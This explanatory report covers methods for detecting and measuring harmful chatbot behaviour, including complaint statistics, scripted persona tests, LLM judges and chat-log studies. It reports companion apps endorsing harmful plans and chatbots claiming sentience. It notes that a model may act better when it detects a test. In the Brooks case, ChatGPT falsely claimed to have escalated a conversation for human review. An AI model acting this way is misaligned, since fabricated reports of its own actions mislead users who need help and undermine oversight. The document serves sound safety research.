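Suppose an app normally gets nine harassment complaints a week. If people complain independently, the standard deviation is the square root of nine, or three, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is 18. A count above 18 would occur by chance in about one week in 400. Complaints often cluster because people read each other's posts, so it is safer to calculate the standard deviation from the baseline weeks.

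A control chart can miss a small but lasting rise. If the next four counts are 12, 13, 11 and 14, each is well below the chart's limit of 18, but together they exceed the baseline by 14 complaints. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of each count's difference from the baseline. Random highs and lows tend to cancel out, while a lasting rise keeps adding to the total. *ELKI* (2019), a guide to a free data-analysis library, describes a version that searches a finished series for the point where the average changed. This version resamples the data many times to estimate how likely such a change is to occur by chance.

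The next step is to compare the date of the change with the app's release dates. The investigator should list the releases before looking at the complaints, to avoid picking whichever update fits. Gradual rollouts help because some people have the new version while others still have the old one. If complaints rise only among people with the new version, news coverage is an unlikely cause. But a company can change the model on its servers without changing the app's version number, so this comparison isn't always possible.

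Software can also compare versions. *Emerging App Issue Identification via Online Joint Sentiment-Topic Tracing* (2020) measured how much the wording of each negative topic changed from one version to the next, and flagged changes more than 1.25 standard deviations above the average. This is useful for deciding what to read first, but the method will flag some topics even after a release that broke nothing, because the limit was set so that about 10 percent of topics would count as unusual.

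Analysts can also track disproportionality over time, and general publicity affects it less than it affects a raw count. But they usually calculate it from all reports to date, so it responds slowly to change. Suppose the hypothetical app with 40 harassment mentions in 2,000 reviews gets 10 more in its next 100. The overall ratio rises only from 10 to 11.9, while the ratio for the new reviews alone is 50. Calculating the ratio separately for recent reviews therefore makes a sudden fault easier to detect.

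A rise means more when something comparable stays level. These weekly counts are hypothetical.

| Complaints per week | Before the update | After, if the update caused a fault | After, if the app was in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, updated app | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Billing, updated app | 50 | 52 | 190 |
| Harassment, similar app with no update | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Harassment complaints quadruple in both cases, but billing complaints stay level in one and nearly quadruple in the other. The rise in billing complaints suggests that people in that case were angry with the app in general. Comparison with the app that had no update helps rule out causes that affect all companion apps, such as a school holiday or a news story about them.

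### Publicity or a product change?

This comparison does not work when the publicity is about the behaviour that the investigator is counting. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side effects that patients and doctors reported to the national monitoring centre.

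Before any news coverage, the centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to 25.5 after newspaper articles in early 2018, and to 79 while four television items ran between September and November. The tablets had changed the year before, so the timing strongly suggests that television caused most of the later rise.

The researchers compared symptoms mentioned in the broadcasts with unmentioned ones that had been about as rare, to see whether viewers were repeating what they had heard.

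| Symptom | On television? | Reports a month before any coverage | Reports a month after the television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| "Brain zaps" | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug withdrawal | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts rose by far the most. But reports of dizziness, which the broadcasts didn't mention, rose as much as reports of brain zaps. The broadcasts seem to have increased reporting in general as well as reports of the symptoms they named.

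MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the *nocebo effect*, in which people feel worse because they expect to. But some patients may already have had the symptoms and reported them after learning from television that others had them too. Counts of reports can't distinguish between these explanations. Publicity about a chatbot creates a similar problem, and some users will also provoke the chatbot to see whether the story is true.

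Two changes to the thyroid medicine Eltroxin show how much the order of events matters. When its maker changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in New Zealand in 2007, reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months. *The Nocebo Effect* presents this increase as a psychological reaction, because the active ingredient was the same. After the formula changed in Israel in February 2011, doctors began to see patients with signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that health professionals did not know about the new formula at the time and so did not blame it.

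Publicity is a much weaker explanation for the Israeli cases, because the complaints came before doctors knew of the change. Patients may still have noticed that their tablets were different. The Israeli cases also make the New Zealand reports harder to dismiss, because inert ingredients could affect how much of a drug the body absorbs. In New Zealand, the change and the alarm about it overlapped, so the number of reports can't show how much each contributed.

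In *Cyclin-dependent kinase 4/6 inhibitors and interstitial lung disease*, a study of cancer drugs, the researchers checked for the effect of publicity by repeating their analysis with only the reports made before a warning from the US drug regulator. The Replika complaints would pass a similar check, since they peaked before Vice's article. A pattern that appears only after news coverage may still be real, but the reports alone are not good evidence of it.

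When a company releases an update to everyone on the same day that a newspaper reports the fault, neither the dates of complaints nor a comparison with billing complaints can show which event caused a rise in complaints. Investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on when people complained, such as dated conversations or tests of the old and new versions. It can also help if the fault disappears when the company restores the old version, provided that investigators check conversations as well as complaints, which may fade with the news anyway. Drug investigators similarly give extra weight to a symptom that stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume.

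### False alarms from many comparisons

An investigator who monitors 50 apps for 20 kinds of complaint makes 1,000 comparisons. If each has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, one scan would produce an average of 10 false alarms, and weekly scans would produce about 520 a year.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common real faults are. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a real fault and the method detects 80 percent of them. It would raise 16 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. With only five real faults, it would raise four correct alarms and still about 10 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms would be wrong.

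A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms. If each of 1,000 comparisons must pass at 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, the chance of even one false alarm stays below 1 percent, but the stricter threshold will miss many real faults in small apps. *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations* (2026) uses a milder approach that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. An investigator might accept that one alarm in ten will be wrong to miss fewer faults.

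Very large collections have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. With ten million reviews on each side, a difference between 2.00 and 2.02 percent would be significant at the 1 percent level. The investigator should therefore consider the size of the ratio as well as the test result.

The investigator can easily check the alarms by repeating the test on the next month's reviews. Of the 10 false alarms, only 0.1 on average should pass the same 1 percent threshold again. This check works for alarms caused by chance but not for those caused by bias, because a protest that continues into the next month will raise the same alarm again.

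Investigators can also estimate their error rate by testing the method on complaints that they already know it should or should not flag. The study of the two cancer drugs used side effects already on the drugs' labels, which the method should detect, and symptoms such as headache, which it should not link to the combination. For chatbots, investigators could use a fault that the company has confirmed, which the method should detect, and forgotten passwords, which should not raise an alarm in a month when nothing happened to the login system. If they do, the method's other alarms are less trustworthy.

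Published alarms can frighten people before anyone has checked them. Hammad and colleagues cite an early signal linking statins, which lower cholesterol, to the fatal nerve disease ALS, though later studies found no increased risk. They want regulators to lead a group that would set standards for sharing such findings. As employees of the drug company Takeda, they have an interest in fewer public alarms, but the statin case supports their concern. Publishing the number of comparisons too would help, because readers could then judge how many alarms to expect by chance.

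### Ranking signals by severity

Count-based thresholds are unsuitable for the most serious complaints. A chatbot that asks a child for sexual pictures might produce one report in a year, from a parent who happened to see the screen, and no ratio or control chart would flag it.

Drug regulators handle such cases with a separate list. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* describes its list of designated medical events as a "safety net" that applies regardless of statistical criteria. The list consists mostly of events that medicines often cause, along with some that are too serious to miss. The agency's methods guideline also recommends a lower report threshold for children, because fewer reports about them arrive. Children rarely write app reviews, so the same adjustment makes sense for chatbots.

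A workable rule for chatbots has three parts:

1. Write a short list of behaviours so dangerous that a person reads every report of them within a day, such as sexual conduct towards a child or encouragement of suicide. One credible report, meaning one that describes a specific and plausible incident, is enough to open an inquiry.
2. Sort all other signals by severity, then by the number of independent accounts. Where severity is similar, put a signal higher if the harm is hard to reverse, if it mainly affects vulnerable people or if many people use the feature involved.
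3. Keep some staff time for the most frequent complaints, however mild. A small harm to a million people can add up to more than a severe harm to one.

The criteria in the second part follow the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which also takes account of whether the harm is preventable. Applied to four invented signals, the rule gives this order:

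| Signal | Independent accounts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a 12-year-old for a nude photo | 1 | Open an inquiry the same day |
| Told users to stop taking prescribed medicine | 6 | Investigate next |
| Flirted after a clear refusal | 40 | Investigate after that |
| Replied too slowly | 900 | Send to the engineers |

A single report can justify an inquiry, even though it could be false or planted by a rival or a prankster. Opening an inquiry means asking for the conversation and testing the app, which doesn't accuse the company of anything. Ignoring one real report could leave a child in danger, while the investigator loses only some days of work if 19 out of 20 inquiries find nothing.

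The list has to stay short. The European Medicines Agency warns that giving priority to every report that mentions a death may produce many false signals, since sick people also die of their illnesses. Similarly, "mentions a child" would be too broad because it would include every complaint from a parent about a homework app getting a sum wrong.

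## How do chat logs and scripted tests measure what reviews cannot?

Control charts and disproportionality ratios help an investigator choose which complaints to examine, but they only count complaints. To find out how often a chatbot does something, the investigator must observe conversations. In a *scripted test*, researchers or simulated users present the same prepared situations to one or more chatbots. A *chat-log study* classifies conversations that real people have had with chatbots.

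### Turning a complaint into a test

An investigator could test the fictional review "it kept flirting after I said no" in six steps.

1. **State the behaviour** precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether it occurred. For example, after the user clearly refuses a romantic approach, the chatbot makes another within its next ten replies.
2. **Rebuild the setting**, including the user's stated age, the chatbot's persona, the subscription, the app version and the length of the chat so far. If the review leaves these out, try several combinations.
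3. **Repeat the chat** on many fresh accounts, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time.
4. **Add a control condition**, which is the same chat with one thing changed. Here the user could change the subject instead of refusing.
5. **Label blind.** The people who label the chats see only the chatbot's later replies, so they don't know whether the user refused.
6. **Report a rate with its uncertainty.**

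Suppose the chatbot makes another advance in 24 of 200 chats where the user has refused one. The rate is 12 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 17 percent. If it also does so in 26 of 200 control chats without a refusal, refusing made no detectable difference. If it does so in 70 of the control chats, refusing reduced the flirting but did not reliably stop it.

The investigator should count chats instead of replies, because a chatbot that has ignored one refusal may be more likely to ignore the next. Ten bad replies in one chat are therefore weaker evidence than one bad reply in each of ten chats. The 12 percent applies to this script. The share of users who experience the behaviour depends on how many the chatbot approaches and how they respond.

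Small details of the setup can decide whether a test is fair. In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen test accounts on ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users under 18. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when the supposed teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and none of those produced a timely alert. Publishing the time of each link, conversation and alert would let readers separately judge the accounts that were fully set up.

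### Testing companion apps with invented users

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine invented users, or *personas*. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a man who resents women over his lack of a sexual relationship.

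Language models drafted the persona descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the best ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then played the personas. A second program scored each message before Replika received it. If the message didn't fit the persona or the scenario, Gemini rewrote it, up to twice.

Each persona had a paid Replika account in girlfriend or boyfriend mode. Because companion apps can behave differently on a new account, the personas first had about 40 exchanges of small talk. They then went through nine risky scenarios, each capped at 15 turns. GPT-5 labelled 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, but the rate varied greatly between scenarios.

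| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Making up for having eaten (eating disorder) | 62.5% |
| Substance use (PTSD) | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual role-play (all personas) | 48.6% |
| Withdrawal from other people (depression) | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasy (incel) | 31.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts (depression) | 0% |
| All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Replika did harm mostly by agreeing with the personas. One persona felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". When a persona announced a risky intention and Replika answered supportively, 71.8 percent of the replies were harmful. A real user might well have liked these replies, so one-star reviews would be a poor place to look for them.

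The rates for single scenarios rest on very few conversations. The published percentages fit 16 exchanges per persona and scenario, which suggests that each persona went through each scenario once. The 62.5 percent would then be 20 of 32 replies in two chats, and the 31.2 percent would come from a single chat. Another run could give very different figures. The overall rate also depends on how much small talk it includes. In the scenarios alone, about 18 percent of replies were harmful.

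To check GPT-5's labels, the researchers labelled 250 exchanges themselves and found that it was right 86.8 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than the roughly 85 percent a judge would have scored by never flagging anything.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7 percent of 1,586 replies were harmful. Because both tests used the same personas and scenarios, comparing their results is much fairer than comparing the two apps' reviews. But every persona had a condition or an extreme outlook, so the tests can't show whether either app treats vulnerable people worse than others.

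### Companion apps and general chatbots in a crisis

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. They used six personas, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each persona appeared at two stages of a crisis, thinking about suicide without a plan and planning it. They ran each combination of chatbot, persona and stage ten times, producing 960 chats of 20 turns each.

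GPT-5.4 labelled every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care, and seven kinds of protective behaviour, such as referring the user to help. One reply could get several labels.

| Chatbot | Chats with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
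| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% |

The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful labels per chat and the general chatbots 5.0, though the general chatbots' average would be about 2.7 without Grok. So the two groups do differ, but the difference doesn't apply to every product.

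The results also depend on the threshold for counting a chat as a failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 look fairly safe in the table, but each got at least one harmful label in nearly half of its chats (48.3 and 46.7 percent). By the lower threshold of one harmful label, every chatbot failed often.

Each row of the table is based on 120 chats. Five or more harmful labels appeared in 12 of Claude Sonnet 5's chats and 20 of GPT-5.5's, which gives confidence intervals of about 6 to 17 percent and 11 to 24 percent. The test can't reliably rank these two models, but the gap between them and the companion apps is too large to be explained by chance. The intervals cover only these six personas, so the uncertainty about real users is greater.

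Comparing the two stages acts as a control. When personas moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, Grok's rate rose from 65 to 100 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3 to 10 percent. Replika's average number of harmful labels rose from 6 to 18. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may react more strongly to explicit content and that the simulated users may behave differently at the planning stage.

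Noticing a crisis did not make a chatbot safe. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85 percent of its chats and still had one of the highest rates of harm. It would have scored well on a test that measured only whether the chatbot noticed the user's distress.

Six experts reviewed the label definitions, and at least five agreed with each definition except two. Their agreement supports the definitions but can't show whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a single judge may be biased towards some providers' models. OpenAI makes both the judge and GPT-5.5, so repeating the labelling with another company's model would be a sensible check.

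### How well do LLM judges recognise harm?

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 LLM judges on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The judges labelled each conversation as one of eight kinds of harm or as "no harm". Their accuracy ranged from 26 percent for a small Llama model to about 86 percent for GPT-4o.

Manipulation was the hardest category, and none of the 20 judges reached 80 percent precision on it. Many judges also flagged harmless conversations as harmful. Of 465 harmless conversations, Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417, or 90 percent. GPT-4o, the most accurate judge overall, flagged 25 percent, and a small Qwen model flagged 3 percent.

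Harm is rare in ordinary chats, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags. But the false-alarm rate should be lower there than on this benchmark, because Ren and colleagues selected conversations that several models had already flagged as unsafe.

That selection also limits what the benchmark can show about missed harm. The researchers began with 43,851 excerpts and dropped any that fewer than two of three language models had flagged, so the benchmark excludes subtle manipulation that at least two of the models missed. Its mix of categories also does not reflect how common each harm is in real use, although the paper describes it that way.

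The labels treated as correct may also inflate the judges' scores. One person labelled every conversation, and these labels agreed only moderately with the 20 models' most common answer (a kappa of 0.59). The same person then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers.

Some labels depend on whether the user visibly objects. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* defines unwanted sexual advances by the user's explicit discomfort, refusal or request to stop. If a chatbot makes the same advance to two people, and one types "stop" while the other closes the app in disgust, only the first case clearly fits this definition. Ren and colleagues kept this rule in their instructions but also included sexual conversations that the user enjoys. Their category "sexual behaviour", about 48 percent of the benchmark, therefore mixes harassment with conversations that nobody objected to.

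Scripted tests avoid this problem because the simulated user can object in the same words every time. In real logs, researchers can label each chatbot advance and the user's reaction separately, then report how many advances users refused, enjoyed or left unanswered.

### Whose conversations are in the logs?

The value of a chat-log study depends on how the researchers got the logs. The Replika excerpts in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* come from screenshots that users chose to post on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. The researchers classified 29.3 percent of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour. People post chats that are funny, touching or shocking and rarely post dull ones, so this figure can't be the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful. Some users also provoked the behaviour, as in a popular challenge where they gave Replika virtual weapons to see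 what it would do.

Even as a share of posted excerpts, 29.3 percent is probably too high. People labelled 2,000 randomly drawn excerpts and found harm in 454, or 22.7 percent. GPT-4o labelled the other 33,390 alone and flagged nearly 30 percent. With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, so GPT-4o presumably applied the labels more freely than people did.

Posted chat excerpts are much better than reviews for seeing what a chatbot said. If the screenshots are authentic, they can show that Replika produced a certain kind of message and that many users received it. But a user can crop out the message that prompted the reply.

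Donated logs can include everything before and after a disturbing message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. Journalists had investigated and confirmed the events in some of the logs.

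A language model labelled each message using 28 definitions. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. A reviewer who fell in love with a chatbot could hardly reconstruct this sequence from memory or count how often it happened.

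Conversations also continued more than twice as long, on average, after romantic messages as after other messages. The logs can't show whether the chatbot's affection kept people talking or whether people who were already attached would have talked longer anyway.

The logs from 19 people can't show how often chatbot users become delusional, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. Flattery appeared in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages, but the study had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so nobody can tell whether this is unusual.

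Two researchers checked the most serious labels by hand. They accepted only 82 of the 133 messages the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, and 69 of the 81 it had flagged for suicidal thoughts. The paper also gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts, 33.3 percent and 17 percent. The second is probably a mistake, because it matches the 16.7 percent of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

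### What OpenAI's estimates measure

A company can estimate how common a problem is by drawing a random sample of all its conversations, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic's disempowerment study used such a sample. OpenAI has similar data, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis.

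| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With about 800 million weekly users, the first two user rates equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, the figures given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the groups would count them twice.

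Such small percentages are very sensitive to false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged seven users in every 10,000 would produce an estimate of 0.07 percent even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI published no margin of error for these estimates, but it acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change them significantly. It also says it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

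The estimates count users who appear to be in distress, whatever ChatGPT said to them. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, presented them as perhaps the clearest insight yet into episodes of psychosis that ChatGPT causes. But someone might develop psychosis for unrelated reasons, mention it to ChatGPT and get good advice. That person would still be part of the 0.07 percent. Conversely, ChatGPT could give a harmful reply to someone who shows no distress at all. (Landymore also gives 2.4 million as the number of people who confide suicidal thoughts, twice what 0.15 percent of 800 million comes to.)

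Estimating how many distressed users get a harmful reply requires both the number of distressed users and the share who get such a reply. OpenAI published an estimate of the number, but only a change in the rate of bad replies. It said that an update had made replies that fell short of its standards about 65 percent less frequent for mental health and self-harm, and about 80 percent less frequent for emotional reliance. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, so it doesn't give the actual rate.

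OpenAI's scripted tests can't provide the missing rate. In more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests were deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the 8 percent failure rate by 560,000 users, which gives about 45,000, would therefore not be a valid estimate of how many people were affected.

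When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so any estimate of how many replies are harmful depends partly on who defines harm.

*ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (Digital Trends, October 2026) gives later figures from OpenAI, which reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but even a 1 percent failure rate per reply adds up over a long conversation. These figures describe replies in tests, so they don't update the earlier figure for the share of users in distress.

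### How many users does a rare event require?

If a share *p* of users show signs of a crisis, the chance that a random sample of *n* users contains none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the investigator sets this equal to 5 percent. For OpenAI's 0.07 percent:

***n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0007) ≈ 4,280**

The investigator therefore needs a week of conversations from each of about 4,300 randomly chosen users, and has to recognise the case when it appears. An outside researcher who persuaded 500 randomly chosen users to share their logs would have a 30 percent chance of seeing a case.

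One case is too few to estimate the rate well. To estimate it to within about a fifth in either direction, the investigator needs roughly 96 cases, or about 137,000 users. Harmful replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania are rarer still. If 5 percent of those users got one, the investigator would need about 86,000 users for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

Scripted tests avoid this difficulty by creating the situation every time. All 960 of Liao and colleagues' chats involved a suicidal user. By OpenAI's estimate, only one or two of 960 random ChatGPT users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A small test can therefore measure how a chatbot behaves in a rare crisis, but not how often the crisis occurs.

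### What these methods miss

Invented users are more consistent than real ones. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini partly because it could stay in role without interrupting the conversation for safety reasons, and their second program steered it back to the persona when it strayed. A real person might joke, get bored or change their mind after a good reply, so the test may exaggerate how long a risky conversation lasts. It may also understate the danger to someone who has trusted the same companion for a year.

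Test chats are also too short to show what happens after thousands of messages. Liao and colleagues settled on 20 turns, a practical limit for a simulated user, because most pilot chats had converged by about 15. But some people in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

Researchers can only script tests for situations they have thought of, so user complaints are a good source of new scripts. Before reading Replika's reviews, hardly anyone would have thought to test for a blurred selfie followed by a subscription offer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations missed faults that users complained about, partly because nobody had designed a test for them.

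Results can also go out of date, because companion apps can change their models without announcing it. Liao and colleagues annotated the chats between May and July 2026. A model may also detect a test from its artificial wording and behave better than it would with a real user. Researchers can reduce this risk by basing scripts on real messages and testing through the public app, as both companion studies did.

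Real logs avoid most of these problems, but companies control access to them. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the lack of knowledge on companies' intentional secrecy. Outsiders can't draw their own random sample to check OpenAI's estimates, and the company decides which figures to publish. In its first report on teenagers, for example, OpenAI said that they use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average and that fewer than 2 percent chat for over three hours without a break, according to The Indian Express. Neither figure covers what ChatGPT said in the long sessions. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers.

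Companies also have good reason to be careful with these records, because people tell chatbots things they may have told nobody else. Asking each user for permission protects their privacy but brings back self-selection, since someone ashamed of a sexual conversation is probably less likely to agree.

Each method can therefore establish some claims about a chatbot's behaviour but not others.

| Claim | Reviews | Posted or donated logs | Random sample of a company's logs | Scripted tests |
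|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happened at least once | Can suggest it, but a record has to confirm it | Yes, if the log is authentic | Yes | Yes, in the tested setting |
| It recurs | Strong evidence if several independent accounts match | Yes, if it appears in several users' logs | Yes, if the sample is large enough | Yes, across repeated runs, but not necessarily among real users |
| It has a certain prevalence | No | No | Yes, for that company's users at that time, if the labels are accurate | No, only a rate for the script |
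| It caused harm | Can report an injury, but not establish its cause | Can show what preceded the injury, but not what would have happened without the chatbot | Rarely, because most effects occur outside the chat | No, because no real user takes part |

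## What must a complaint contain to be usable as evidence?

A complaint can include the conversation, which a review lacks, but this helps only if someone reads it. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical security flaws in the internet. With Brooks's permission, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words.

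When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation inside the company. When he asked whether this was true, it said his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made this up. It can't send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automatic system has flagged one, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

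Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support then wrote about hallucinations in general and suggested pressing thumbs-down. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but nobody responded to the details.

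Brooks had a complete record, a clear account of the harm and a wish to be contacted, so a better form alone would not have helped him. He needed a recipient who could recognise a serious report and pass it on, and genuine confirmation that the company had received his. False confirmation can be worse than none, because a user who believes that the company is already investigating has no reason to complain elsewhere. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in April in a confrontation with police.

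The reporting system should issue the receipt, not the chatbot. The receipt should give a reference number, name the recipient and list what arrived, so that the user can tell whether the transcript was attached. Users should also be able to check what has happened to their report since. *The Yellow Card App*, from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes an app that lets people track the reports they have submitted. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly.

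### The fields of a usable complaint

Here is how the fictional one-star review "it kept flirting after I said no" might read as a full report.

| Field | The completed report | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Link to the chat, from ten messages before the refusal to the end | To see what the chatbot wrote and what came before it |
| Date and time | 3 March 2026, about 9 p.m. | To compare the incident with updates and news reports |
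| App and model version | Android app 11.2, model unknown | To test the right system |
| Settings | Free account, "friend" mode, no role-play | To rule out a romantic mode that the user had chosen |
| Age band | 18 to 24 | To find cases that may involve minors without collecting birth dates |
| What the user asked to stop | Typed "please stop flirting", then downvoted the next reply. Four more advances followed | To tell an ignored refusal from flirting that nobody had objected to |
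| Consequence | Felt uneasy and deleted the app | To set the priority and decide what other evidence to look for |
| Consent | May email me. May share the chat with researchers but not publish it | To ask questions and have others check the answer |

A link to the conversation is better than a screenshot, because the company can compare it with its own copy and nobody can crop out an awkward message. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Several AI developers wanted a way to generate such links automatically.

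Developers also said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an app or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the exact model and system version, and technical details such as random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a model's answers. Few users could supply these, so the app should add them automatically. The paper also recommends that companies keep a log of the changes in each new model version, without which a version number means little.

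One complaint to the FTC, published by FedScoop, shows why a complaint should include the user's settings. The complainant had cleared ChatGPT's memory and checked that the settings showed nothing saved, but ChatGPT later mentioned the person's name and school. An investigator could repeat those steps. When the complainant asked why this had happened, ChatGPT gave a technical explanation about temporary storage, which is no better as evidence than its promises to Brooks. Another complainant asserted that AI systems "systematically choose deception", which an investigator can't test without a conversation to examine.

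The field for what the user asked the chatbot to stop doing should also record how they asked. Some Replika reviewers reported that downvotes and stop commands had failed, and a broken downvote button needs a different fix from a model that continues after a typed refusal.

Under "consequence", users should describe only what happened to them, because a single user can't judge harm to society. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that developers should judge that harm separately from harm to individuals, because flattery may look minor in one conversation but be severe across many.

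Every field that requires special knowledge should allow the answer "unknown", or people will guess. It would also help to separate what users saw from what they suspect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification scheme for AI failures in which each label is either "known" or "potential". A complaint form could do the same, marking "the chatbot asked for a photo" as known and "an employee was typing" as potential.

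Consent to follow-up matters because even a good report leaves questions unanswered. Most of the food-poisoning reviews that New York wanted to investigate stayed unresolved because the reviewers were never interviewed.

### Where complaints go now

Users can already report chatbots through several routes, but none combines these details with public access and independent checking. In the UK, the Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected harm from medicines and medical devices, including some mental-health apps.

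| Route | What it collects | Who can analyse the reports | What the public can see | Are the accounts verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 12 to 15 fields, 6 to 9 of them required | OpenAI | The form offers no route to publication | Depends on OpenAI |
| FTC complaint | Mostly the complainant's own account | Law-enforcement agencies | Totals, and texts released on request, including about 200 about AI companies | No |
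| AI Incident Database | 19 fields, 7 required | Anyone | Published incidents and the reports behind them | Not necessarily, since an alleged harm is enough |
| Yellow Card | Suspected problems with healthcare products | The MHRA | The app shows report numbers for medicines and vaccines | Not when submitted |
| FLARE-AI | 17 to 30 fields, 6 required | Recipients the user chooses | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient |

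The field counts come from Longpre and colleagues, who examined the existing forms between July 2025 and January 2026. Only three of the 12 systems they compared accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's content form did not, and the researchers found no process for sharing its reports with other organisations.

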